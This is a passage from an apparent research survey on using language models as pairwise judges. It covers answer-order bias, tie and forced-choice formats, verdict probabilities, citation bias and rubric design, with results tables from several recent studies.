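Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested repeated calls and order swaps together. They ran 17 judges three to five times per pair on MT-bench and on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 and turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning.

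The table shows how often the verdict reversed after a swap. The last column gives an upper limit on the reversals that chance could explain on JudgeBench. For example, 98.7% of Qwen 3 8B's runs matched the majority verdict for their pair, so two runs could differ on at most about 2.6% of pairs.

| Judge | Reversals, MT-bench | Reversals, JudgeBench | Most that chance could explain, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
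| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Mean of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% | 10.0% |

Answer order clearly affected Qwen 3 8B, whose verdicts hardly changed when the same call was repeated but often changed when the answers were swapped. On JudgeBench, chance could account for every reversal by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A researcher who only repeated calls would have rated Qwen 3 8B as reliable as these two models.

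Yagubyan studied repeated judgments in more detail, with 50 calls per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, and on average 13.6% of calls disagreed with the majority verdict for the pair. The disagreement was concentrated in a few questions. The median question had a rate of 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, respectively.

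Yagubyan randomised the order across the 50 calls, so these figures combine the effects of chance and position. The study also reports a first-position bias in GPT-4o-mini, which preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. However, GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that it may have preferred its own work.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger biases when three models compared summaries at temperature 0. The table shows the number of pairs for which a judge picked the same position in both orders. The last column gives the chance, calculated from the fitted order terms, that a judge picks the second of two equally good summaries, excluding ties.

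| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Chance of picking the second of two equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 55% |

Chance cannot explain a split of 794 to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have a small bias towards the second slot, since its split of 68 to 38 would be unusual by chance. Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively unaffected by position because the uncertainty range of its order term includes zero.

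Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its verdict much less often in the tests by Norman and colleagues, on 12.3% of MT-bench pairs. The two studies used different material and different prompts. Zhang and colleagues required the whole reply to be a single letter, which left no room for a written comparison. The two studies do not show which of these differences mattered.

Answer order also affects judgments of technical material. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as judges of generated code, repaired code and unit tests, which check that a program works. All 26, including models trained to reason and models trained specifically on code, were sensitive to changes such as the order of the answers, the names of variables and misleading comments.

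Of the studies with newer models, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to scientific judgment. It paired experiment designs from published machine-learning papers with copies altered to contain one methodological flaw. The typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. Each judge saw 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to pick the sounder design each time, with no tie option.

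Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did best, picking the original in both orders on 78% to 79% of pairs. They were right in 86% to 88% of single calls, which implies that their verdicts reversed on between 14% and 20% of pairs. GPT-5.5 reversed on 14% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 47%. When a judge was right in only one order, the original usually came first in that order, so most judges favoured the first design. Ebadian and colleagues called each judge once per order, so some reversals are due to chance, but chance would not produce this preference.

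Three judges appear in several of these studies, and their reversal rates vary greatly between tasks.

| Judge | JudgeBench | Tampered ML | LLMAdBench, average across criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 14% | 27% to 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 16% | 21% to 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 47% | 30% to 32% |

These columns are not strictly comparable. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had found easy, which raises the failure rate. LLMAdBench allows ties, so a change from a tie to a win counts as a failure. The models' reasoning settings also differed. Still, the same model's rate ranged from 2% to 47%, which is too wide to treat order sensitivity as a fixed property of a judge. A low rate on a standard benchmark is weak evidence of how the judge will behave on two nearly identical research designs.

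Newer models still sometimes change their verdicts when the order is swapped. In *mimeo* (2026), a study of agent instructions compiled from experts' public work, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the criterion. Because ties were allowed, a judge picking at random among the three options would give the same verdict in both orders a third of the time.

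The order of the answers may matter little when comparing whole systems. *AgentLens* (2026) swapped the order for two pairs of coding agents, one closely matched and one far apart, and all five of its summary measures kept the same direction. Two pairs are too few to generalize from.

### Possible causes inside the model

One proposed cause of position bias is causal attention, which limits a language model to earlier text when it processes each word. The model can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Swapping the answers changes their labels and also which one the model processes with access to the other.

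Position encoding, the part of the model that represents where each word is in the text, may also contribute to position bias. Many models encode the distance between words, and some encodings weaken the influence of distant text. The first answer is farther than the second from the point where the model writes its verdict, so it could have less influence on the result.

Both features explain how order could matter, but they don't predict which answer benefits. Causal attention and some form of position encoding are standard in language models, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the first research design. Training, the task or the prompt must also play a part. The swap experiments above can't identify the component responsible because they changed only the input. A direct test would change how attention passes between the two answers and check whether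 the bias disappears.

Ebadian and colleagues took the pairs that a judge got right in only one order, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to check whether the judge's reasoning when it was right identified the planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning did so in 801 of 871 cases (92%), so it could usually find the flaw in these pairs, even though it chose the flawed design when the answers were swapped. In one published example, a model treated the exclusion of failed runs as a warning sign in one order and as a good way to isolate the effect in the other.

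Ebadian and colleagues tentatively suggest that reading the flawed design first distorts the model's assessment of the original. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported lower confidence when the original came second. This offers some support for the idea that the first text affects how the model processes the second, but it does not establish the cause, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its verdict.

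Order effects can also depend on what the answers contain. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) placed the same plain answer in both slots, and the judges always called a tie. Order affected them only when one answer showed citations and the other did not. The study concludes that these judges have no general preference for a slot, but that conclusion is too strong because a judge can easily see that two identical texts are equal. Two different answers of equal quality would be a harder test.

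### Remedies that keep every pair

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this among other measures but reports no test of it. The 2023 prompt by Zheng and colleagues included such an instruction, yet GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 65% of pairs in their position-bias test. The instruction was clearly not enough, though its effect is unknown without a comparison to the same prompt with the instruction removed.

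Averaging the two orders is more dependable. It stops either answer from benefiting from its position, but it can't recover a preference that the bias has hidden. When Claude Haiku 4.5 picks whichever summary comes second in both orders, the average is a tie. Researchers have then paid for two calls without learning which summary is better, and they still need another judge.

Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the judge's preference reversed when the answers were swapped. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the same rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The rule avoids naming a winner when the judge is inconsistent, but it makes real differences look smaller. If A is better than B on every pair, the judge reverses on 40% of them, and a tie counts as half a win, A scores 80% instead of 100%.

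Fitting a term for answer order can correct for position bias even when one order is much more common than the other. Cai and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preferences with five order-sensitive judges, showing only 5% of the comparisons in the swapped order. A ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting new human votes, while a ranking with an order term for each judge remained stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

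Zhang and colleagues also found that adding an order term to their model helped it predict new verdicts on summaries, raising the probability it assigned to those verdicts by about 14%. This is only indirect evidence of better judging, because the verdicts include the biased judge's own. The usual order term is also a constant, so it will overcorrect some pairs and undercorrect others if citations or small differences in quality change the size of the position bias.

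Pan and colleagues describe another approach, which is to train the judge with methods that reward it for giving the same verdict in both orders. This could make it unnecessary to run the judge twice, but the reward must also depend on accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Researchers would also need to test the trained judge on new kinds of questions, because order sensitivity varies widely between tasks.

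Scoring each answer separately (pointwise scoring) removes any effect of answer order, but Ebadian and colleagues found that every model they tested was less accurate this way than in single pairwise calls, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Accuracy fell least for Claude Opus 4.6, the judge with the strongest position bias. Pointwise scoring is therefore most attractive when a judge is very sensitive to order, though even then it was less accurate than pairwise comparison.

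### Why discarding reversed pairs flatters the judge

Some researchers drop the pairs on which the judge reverses and report its accuracy on the rest. In Tampered ML, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on about 800 of the 1,858 pairs, right in one order on 871, and wrong in both on about 190. Dropping the 871 pairs would raise its accuracy from about two thirds, averaged over both orders, to about 81%.

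| Treatment of reversed pairs | Accuracy | Share of pairs included |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 43% | 100% |
| Count as half right, or average single calls | 66% | 100% |
| Discard | 81% | 53% |

All three figures come from the same verdicts. The 81% fairly describes the judge's accuracy when it is consistent, but it excludes nearly half the pairs. Someone who called this judge once for each new pair would get 66% accuracy.

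Discarding the pairs on which a judge reverses its verdict biases the sample, as dropping ties does. Reversals are more common when the two answers are close in quality, and most of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested reversed more often on JudgeBench than on the easier MT-bench. Discarding these pairs therefore removes many of the comparisons for which a good judge would be most useful.

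Discarding the pairs on which a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers can make the less accurate of two judges look better. Suppose one judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 10 and right in only one on 30. Another is right in both on 75, wrong in both on 15 and right in only one on 10. In single calls, the second judge is more accurate, at 80% against 75%. After researchers discard the split pairs, the first scores 86% and the second 83%, because more of the hard pairs have been removed from the first judge's score.

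Agreement between judges rises in the same way. *WARP* (2026) uses five judges to evaluate generated opinions and counts reversed verdicts as ties. When the judges choose a winner, they agree 85% to 100% of the time, but this excludes the 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts that are ties.

Discarding pairs whose verdict reverses when the answers are swapped can change the size of the effect under study. In *Who Judges Matters*, the measured preference for particular model families rose to about three times the headline estimate when only pairs with consistent verdicts were used. Neither figure is right for all pairs. The headline estimate treats reversals as neutral, which understates real preferences, while the higher figure covers only pairs on which the judge's preference was strong enough to survive a swap.

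Discarding pairs can make sense, for example when a team has more comparisons than it needs for training and prefers a smaller set with fewer errors. Researchers who discard pairs in an evaluation should report the share they dropped and the accuracy on the full set.

### Consistent errors

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. GPT-5.4 judged 81.2% of JudgeBench pairs correctly and 18.8% incorrectly, and its verdict reversed on only 10.5%. Even if it was wrong on every pair where its verdict reversed, it would still have missed the correct answer in both orders on at least 8% of pairs.

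In Tampered ML, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the flawed design in both orders on about one pair in ten. Some of these pairs may be invalid, since human reviewers considered only 86% of the test's pairs valid, and a smaller share of those that the best models missed. But Ebadian and colleagues also found that judges sometimes preferred a flawed design because it was more specific, disclosed more about its procedure or followed common practice. These features don't change with the order, so neither a swap nor an order term will correct the error.

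## Experiments on ties, forced choices and graded scales

Besides testing the order of the answers, researchers can keep that order fixed and change which verdicts the judge may give. This matters most for close pairs, which can end up as ties, weak preferences or guesses.

### Four response formats

Researchers can have the judge choose between A and B, add a tie as a third option, or use five grades with a tie in the middle. A scale with an even number of grades also records the strength of a preference but has no middle grade for a tie.

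Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) print a full template for a graded scale without ties in *CARE*, which describes a method for combining verdicts from several judges. The judge replies with one of six numbers, and the researchers then subtract 3 from it.

| Judge's reply | Meaning | Value after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A is far superior | −3 |
| 1 | A is clearly better | −2 |
| 2 | A is slightly better | −1 |
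| 4 | B is slightly better | +1 |
| 5 | B is clearly better | +2 |
| 6 | B is far superior | +3 |

Under the template, the judge may not answer 3 and must choose 2 or 4 if the answers are very close. It must give the number without an explanation. Zhao and colleagues do the subtraction themselves because they find that language models tend to give positive values. A judge that tends to give high numbers could still favour B on the 0 to 6 scale, but swapping the order of the answers would cancel this along with any position bias.

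Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers, X and Y, and slightly favours whichever is in slot A. With X in slot A, it outputs 2, which is converted to −1. With Y in slot A, it outputs 2 again, but this −1 favours Y, so the researchers have to reverse its sign before averaging the two scores. The average of −1 and +1 is zero, so the pair ends in a tie even though the template doesn't allow ties.

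If a judge rates the answer in slot A far superior in both orders, its scores of −3 and +3 also average zero. The average therefore can't distinguish a slight position bias from a severe one, so researchers need to keep both original verdicts.

As in the satellite example, grades can settle a pair on which the verdict reverses when the order is swapped, because a clear preference in one order outweighs a slight one in the other. Counting "clearly better" twice as much as "slightly better" is a convention. Because the scale has no zero, moving from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" changes the value by two points, while moving from "slightly" to "clearly" changes it by one.

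Still, the grades seem to carry information. Zhao and colleagues combined verdicts from small judges, with at most 14 billion parameters, on five sets of human preferences. On all five, averaging the graded values matched the human choice more often than a majority vote did. The gain was less than one percentage point on one set and about eight on another, where agreement rose from 60.0% to 68.3%. Both methods used the same tie-free verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show whether banning ties helped.

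### Preferences hidden by tied scores

The main argument for forcing a choice is that a judge may be able to tell two answers apart even when it gives them equal scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 separately scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons between two answers to the same question.

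Some of those ties were probably fair, since two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions. But the dataset's reference scores tied on only 16% of pairs. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available values, so small differences between answers often didn't show up in its scores.

Language models favour round numbers. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99 in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for each adjacent number. A longer scale may therefore add few values that the judge uses.

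GPT-5 then compared 7,000 pairs directly. It called a tie on 3.9% of them, while scoring the answers separately had produced ties on 59.8%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal but one answer had a higher reference score. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

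The reference scores, which the study calls an "oracle", are numbers between 0 and 1 that came with the data. The study describes them as proxies for true quality. The 78.5% is therefore the judge's agreement with another rating of general chat answers, and it doesn't show how often the judge would pick the correct answer to a scientific question.

The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of forcing a choice. The pairwise prompt discouraged ties but didn't ban them. The judge could also see both answers at once, and the pairwise prompt listed relevance as a criterion where the scoring prompt listed accuracy. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

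In the study, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring when the judge had to choose among four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, separate scoring achieved 26% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while comparing all six pairs achieved 12%. With GPT-5, the figures were 80% and 69%. These tests used only 100 and 40 questions, respectively, but they suggest that fewer ties may not lead to better selection.

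Reducing ties between separately scored answers had a similarly modest effect. On 500 questions, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of questions with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the share of correct choices only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Verdict probabilities

Researchers can also detect a weak preference without changing the response format, by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token before it writes its verdict. A judge that gives A a probability of 55% and one that gives it 95% will both normally write "A".

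This is especially useful after an order swap. Suppose answer X is in slot A and the judge gives it a probability of 90%. After the swap, Y is in slot A and gets 60%, which leaves 40% for X. The two written verdicts contradict each other, but X's average probability is 65%.

The judgment-distribution paper tested this idea in 2025 on GPT-4o and three small open models. It used MT-bench and RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 answer pairs, each with a labelled winner. Averaging over the probabilities was more accurate than taking the most likely verdict or score in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and type of question.

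The gains were small for the strongest judge. When GPT-4o chose between A and B without writing an explanation, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 89.7% to 90.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, which did better with an explanation, improved from 68.9% to 74.2%.

Much of the benefit for weak judges comes from combining the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a verdict. With a tie option, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 56.7% of RewardBench pairs when the researchers combined its two written verdicts, counting a tie as half right. When they instead merged the probabilities and took the most likely verdict, accuracy rose to 73.1%. For GPT-4o, whose verdicts depended less on order, the same change raised accuracy only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

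The probabilities also show that some tied scores hide a preference. When GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores were equal on 17% of RewardBench pairs. In 72% of those ties, the better answer had the higher probability-weighted average score. For Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of pairs were tied, and the better answer had the higher average in 69% of those. This supports the finding from GPT-5's direct comparisons, which used a different method and different data.

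Having the judge explain its choice before giving a verdict can remove most of this information. On MT-bench, the typical spread of GPT-4o's pairwise verdict probabilities was 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the model has argued for A, it assigns nearly all the probability to A. This is a drawback for scientific questions, where a judge may need to work through the problem before deciding. The paper tested only short explanations by older models, so its results may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

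Researchers can also ask the judge to state a probability in words. The best-of-N study compared this with reading the probabilities directly from the model, using 490 pairs. The stated probabilities differed from the observed win rates by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 27 for the probabilities read from the model. In the group where the probabilities read from the model averaged 98% for A, A won only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities could also be too high. Where they averaged 69%, A won 46% of the time.

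### Two, three or five options

The judgment-distribution paper also compared three scales using averaged probabilities. The table gives results for GPT-4o without an explanation and for Llama-3.1-8B with one. The last column is the squared difference between the judge's predicted preference and the average human vote, so lower is better.

| Judge and scale | RewardBench accuracy | MT-bench accuracy | MT-bench squared error |
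|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, A or B | 90.5% | 85.9% | 0.101 |
| GPT-4o, with a tie | 90.4% | 85.4% | 0.097 |
| GPT-4o, five grades | 89.5% | 85.8% | 0.087 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, A or B | 74.2% | 80.0% | 0.126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a tie | 73.2% | 78.1% | 0.155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five grades | 70.0% | 77.1% | 0.142 |

In all four comparisons, judges were most accurate when they chose between A and B, but for GPT-4o the advantage was one point or less. The weaker judge lost more accuracy as the number of options grew.

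These accuracy tests favour the format without ties because a judge can never gain full credit for calling a tie. Every RewardBench pair has a winner, and the MT-bench accuracy figures cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which all the human voters chose the same winner. The squared error covers all 1,814 pairs, including those where people called ties or disagreed, and by that measure GPT-4o did best with five grades. The comparison doesn't include a graded scale without a middle option, so it can't show how the *CARE* template would perform.

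### Three meanings of a tie

The main evidence for allowing ties comes from TraceJudgeBench, a test set published in September 2026 with *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. Each pair contains a plain answer and one that displays citations. The pairs are divided into groups, and the meaning of a tie depends on the group.

In the first group, the two answers have the same content. One question is whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say yes and give the same evidence. One repeats that evidence in a block of citations, but the right verdict is still a tie.

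The second group has 100 borderline pairs, in which both answers reach the same conclusion from the same main evidence but the plain one is slightly more specific. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in only one pair, and at least one of them called a tie in 96. For these pairs, a judge can reasonably call a tie to report that the difference is too small to matter.

The third group has 100 pairs with a moderate but real gap between the two answers. In one pair, the question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers say Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain one includes the fact that links the people who settled there to the Black Seminoles. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. A tie on those pairs means the judge missed a difference that people could see.

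The last group is closest to scientific reasoning, where two answers can reach the same result but only one gives a complete argument. For example, both could say that the satellite speeds up, while only one explains why its kinetic energy grows.

### A tie option did not stop the citation bias

One test used 200 pairs of answers to general-knowledge questions. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one was decorated with citations. GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer in 85.8% of comparisons, called a tie in the other 14.2% and never chose the plain one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the decorated answer in 50.9% of comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. The prompt told all three models to call a tie if the answers were equally good, so offering a tie option is not enough to prevent a preference for superficial features.

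Length doesn't explain the result. When the researchers padded one copy without adding citations, GPT-5.5 chose the shorter copy 99.5% of the time. When they added only the source titles to one copy, it chose that copy 58.8% of the time, which suggests that the appearance of authority mattered.

The bias toward citations mainly affected choices between answers with the same conclusion. When only one answer was correct, the judges chose it at least 93% of the time in the reported tests, whether it was the one with citations or the plain one.

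Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie on nearly half of the identical-content comparisons and almost always chose the decorated copy in the rest. If ties were forbidden, its choices on the tied half might follow the same pattern, which would increase the citation bias, or they might be random, which would only add noise, as in the coin-flip example. The study didn't repeat the comparisons with ties forbidden, so a researcher would have to test this before banning them.

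### Stricter instructions and lost differences

The study then tried five increasingly strict prompts. The first asked for the better answer overall. The second warned the judge not to prefer an answer merely because it looked well sourced. The third told it to ignore citation format, length and polish unless they changed something that mattered to the task. The fourth put correctness first and allowed completeness of support to break a tie. The fifth, and strictest, required a tie if both final answers were correct and the answers differed only in presentation, supporting detail or how specific the reasoning was.

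With the strictest type of prompt, all three judges called a tie in 100% of comparisons of identical content, so the citation preference disappeared. But stricter prompts also produced ties on the pairs with a moderate gap, as the table shows.

| Judge | Overall quality | Citation warning | Ignore presentation | Correctness first | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
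| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 9% | 28.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 3% | 17% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 57% | 48% |

The last column is weak evidence that the judges couldn't detect the gap, because the strictest prompt told them to ignore missing steps in the support, so a tie was the reply that followed the instructions. The fourth prompt is a better test because it explicitly allowed them to use those missing steps as a tiebreaker.

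Under that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie at least once on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs, and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so on 33. People had called ties on nine of the pairs, and each model tied only five of those nine. Ties placed at random would have matched about four of them for Claude and three for DeepSeek, so the extra ties had little relation to human uncertainty.

GPT-5.5 avoided this trade-off, so the right level of strictness depends on the judge. With the correctness-first prompt, it called a tie in 398 of 400 comparisons between a complete plain answer and its decorated counterpart, and still picked the better answer in 99% of comparisons with a moderate gap.

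How often a judge prefers the complete answer also depends on what the other answer leaves out. The researchers built 50 more pairs from questions about company accounts, in which one answer skipped a step in the arithmetic. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the complete answer in 94% of these pairs, compared with 71.5% of the general-knowledge pairs. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, the rate was lower on the accounting pairs, at 46% compared with 79%.

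When the researchers reworded the correctness-first prompt without changing its meaning, Claude still preferred the complete arithmetic 91% of the time and never called a tie. It called a tie every time when they required one for matching final answers. A prompt for judging scientific reasoning should therefore state whether a more complete argument can decide between two answers with the same conclusion.

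### Removing the citations before the comparison

The same study proposes a two-step method called TRACE. In the first call, the judge converts both answers into records with fixed fields, including the final answer, the supporting facts, the links between them and any missing support. It removes source titles, citation marks and other display features. In the second call, the judge compares the records without seeing the original answers.

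All five judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons with a moderate gap, and none chose the worse one. The three commercial judges also called a tie on every pair with identical content. An earlier version of the method, whose first step kept only what was relevant to correctness, could lose the difference in support.

TRACE also changed the ranking of four kinds of answer, which were compared on 200 questions with ties worth half a point. Under GPT-5.5's ordinary judging, complete answers with citations scored 98% and complete plain answers scored 67%. With TRACE, both scored 83%. A tie was the correct outcome for most comparisons between these two kinds, so if ties had not been allowed, the ranking would have depended on how the judge broke them.

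However, the test may overstate how well the method works. The records have a field for missing support, and the researchers planted a missing step in the moderate-gap pairs. The first call may therefore be enough to determine which answer is worse, and the second may add little. The results don't show how much each call contributes, or how well the method would handle a flaw that the records have no field for.

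TRACE uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. With GPT-5.5, the correctness-first prompt achieved almost the same results on these pairs in one call.

### Human raters without a middle option

Presser and Schuman (1980), in *The Measurement of a Middle Position in Attitude Surveys*, randomly assigned respondents to answer questions with or without an explicit middle option. Many more people chose the middle when it was offered, but the balance between the two opposing sides usually changed little. Offering the middle option had more effect on people who held their opinions weakly.

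Judges may not behave in the same way, because opinion questions differ from comparisons between answers and a language model's forced choices may all follow the same cue. The citation results are a good reason not to assume that a model's forced choices will split like human ones. If they did, removing ties would rarely change which system wins.

Developers have also used tie-free scales to collect human preferences for training. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues asked raters to choose one of two answers and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, with the last grade also covering raters who were unsure. Raters have to choose an answer on this scale, but it still marks the close pairs, so researchers can give them less weight. The *CARE* template's "slightly better" is less informative, because it covers both small real differences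 and pairs that the judge can't separate.

A judge's verdict probabilities might help to identify those pairs, but so far they are a poor substitute for asking several people whether they see a difference. On 961 MT-bench comparisons with several human votes, the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities had a rank correlation of only 0.19 to 0.27 with the spread of the votes. There was no correlation for Llama-3.1-8B's direct choices.

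### When to use a tie-free scale

A tie-free scale makes sense when someone has to pick one answer from every pair, such as when choosing which of two research plans to run. The judge then only has to do better than chance on close pairs. The 66.3% agreement on the closest pairs in the best-of-N study suggests that a strong judge can do this on chat answers, but researchers would still need to check whether it can do so on their own kind of question.

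Forced choices are harder to justify when measuring whether one system is better than another, because they add noise or bias. A tie option is the better default here, provided the prompt specifies which differences are too small or irrelevant to count.

A tie-free scale needs an order swap whatever its purpose, and researchers should report how many pairs average to zero after the swap. They should not break those ties by taking the first verdict, because that would restore the position bias that the swap removed. If a tie must be broken, a random choice is safer, or an expert can look at the pair.

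Researchers should also include pairs with the same content but different presentation, such as one version with citations and one without. If ties are not allowed and each pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. A judge that chose the version with citations in 85 of 100 such pairs would be unsuitable for forced choices, even if its verdicts were the same in both orders.

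A second set of pairs should have small differences that experts have confirmed, such as a missing step in a derivation. Running the same pairs with and without a tie option would show how many of the judge's ties hide a correct preference. None of these four studies made that comparison while holding everything else constant, so the benefit of the tie-free format alone has not been measured for scientific answers.

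## Experiments on rubrics

Researchers can also change only the judge's criteria and keep the answers, their order and the response scale fixed. The choice of criteria can determine which answer wins, as with the first pair of satellite answers.

### From one instruction to a weighted checklist

The simplest rubric is an instruction to choose the better answer, and the judge decides what "better" means. General criteria, such as the correctness and helpfulness that Zheng and colleagues used for mathematics, are the same for every question. A question-specific checklist contains the points that a good answer to that question should include, usually with a weight for each.

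For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with a checklist of 10 to 30 items. Each item is a statement that is either true or false of an answer, with a whole-number weight between −10 and 10. Weights of 8 to 10 mark points that an acceptable answer must have, while weights of 1 to 3 mark optional extras. Negative weights mark faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

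To turn the checklist into a verdict, the judge can mark each item separately and a program can add up the weights, or the judge can read the whole list and give one overall score or preference. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (not the position-bias study of the same name), took the second approach and showed their judges the items without weights. The judge then has to weight the items itself, in a way that nobody can inspect and that may change from one pair to the next.

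### A rubric for one question

Suppose drag lowers a satellite's circular orbit from 400 km above the Earth to 300 km. Does the satellite speed up or slow down, and by how much?

The first answer correctly gives the satellite's speed increase as about 57 m/s, to 7.73 km/s. Its explanation is that gravity accelerates anything that falls, and that falling 100 km adds 57 m/s. That inference is wrong because a 100 km fall without drag would add about 114 m/s. The satellite gains only half as much because drag removes half the energy that gravity supplies.

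The second answer starts from the formula for the speed of a circular orbit, √(GM/r), which shows that a lower orbit is faster. It cites tracking records in which satellites circle the Earth in less time as they descend. It also states that the formula fails in the final plunge, when the orbit is no longer nearly circular. But it miscalculates the new speed as 7.83 km/s and so reports a gain of about 160 m/s.

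| Criterion | First answer | Second answer | Weights, set 1 | Weights, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: gives a gain of 50 to 65 m/s | Yes | No | 6 | 4 |
| Validity: derives the change from orbital speed or energy | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Evidence: cites an observation that supports the direction of the change | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty: says when the calculation stops being accurate | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
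| Result | | | First wins, 6 to 4 | Second wins, 6 to 4 |

Changing the weights changes the winner, even though the marks stay the same. The first set suits an engineer who only needs the numerical answer, while the second suits a reader who will apply the method to other orbits and can redo the arithmetic. A judge given no weights has to choose between these purposes itself.

### Whether criteria change a pairwise verdict

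*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested all three levels of detail on 654 pairs of web applications. The applications in each pair came from two models given the same request, and two annotators with a background in software engineering chose the better one or called a tie. The judges used no criteria, 1-to-5 ratings on four general criteria (functionality, appearance, code quality and interactivity), or a checklist of about 30 yes-or-no tests for that request.

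When the judges saw both applications together, the three versions agreed with the annotators about equally often. Models that reason at length before answering did better without criteria. General criteria also had little effect on position bias. GPT-4.1 preferred the same application in both orders on 83% of pairs without criteria and 85% with them, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 90% and 88%.

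In pointwise scoring, the checklist clearly beat the 1-to-5 ratings.

| Judge | Pointwise, 1-to-5 ratings | Pointwise, checklist | Pairwise, 1-to-5 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.1% |

The figures are rates of agreement with the annotators. A judge that sees only one application has to decide what deserves a 3 and what deserves a 4, and yes-or-no questions remove much of that difficulty. In a pairwise comparison, the other application already serves as the standard. The annotators had consulted the same checklists when they chose the winners, which may explain some of the pointwise gain. It also makes the lack of any pairwise gain more convincing, since the experiment was biased in the checklist's favour.

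This result may not carry over to scientific questions. The checklists in *WebDevJudge* mostly stated what the request implied, so a capable judge could work out most of the items. A scientific checklist can contain knowledge that the judge lacks. The first item of the satellite rubric states the correct range, so it works like a reference answer, and providing a reference answer sharply reduced GPT-4's errors in the 2023 study.

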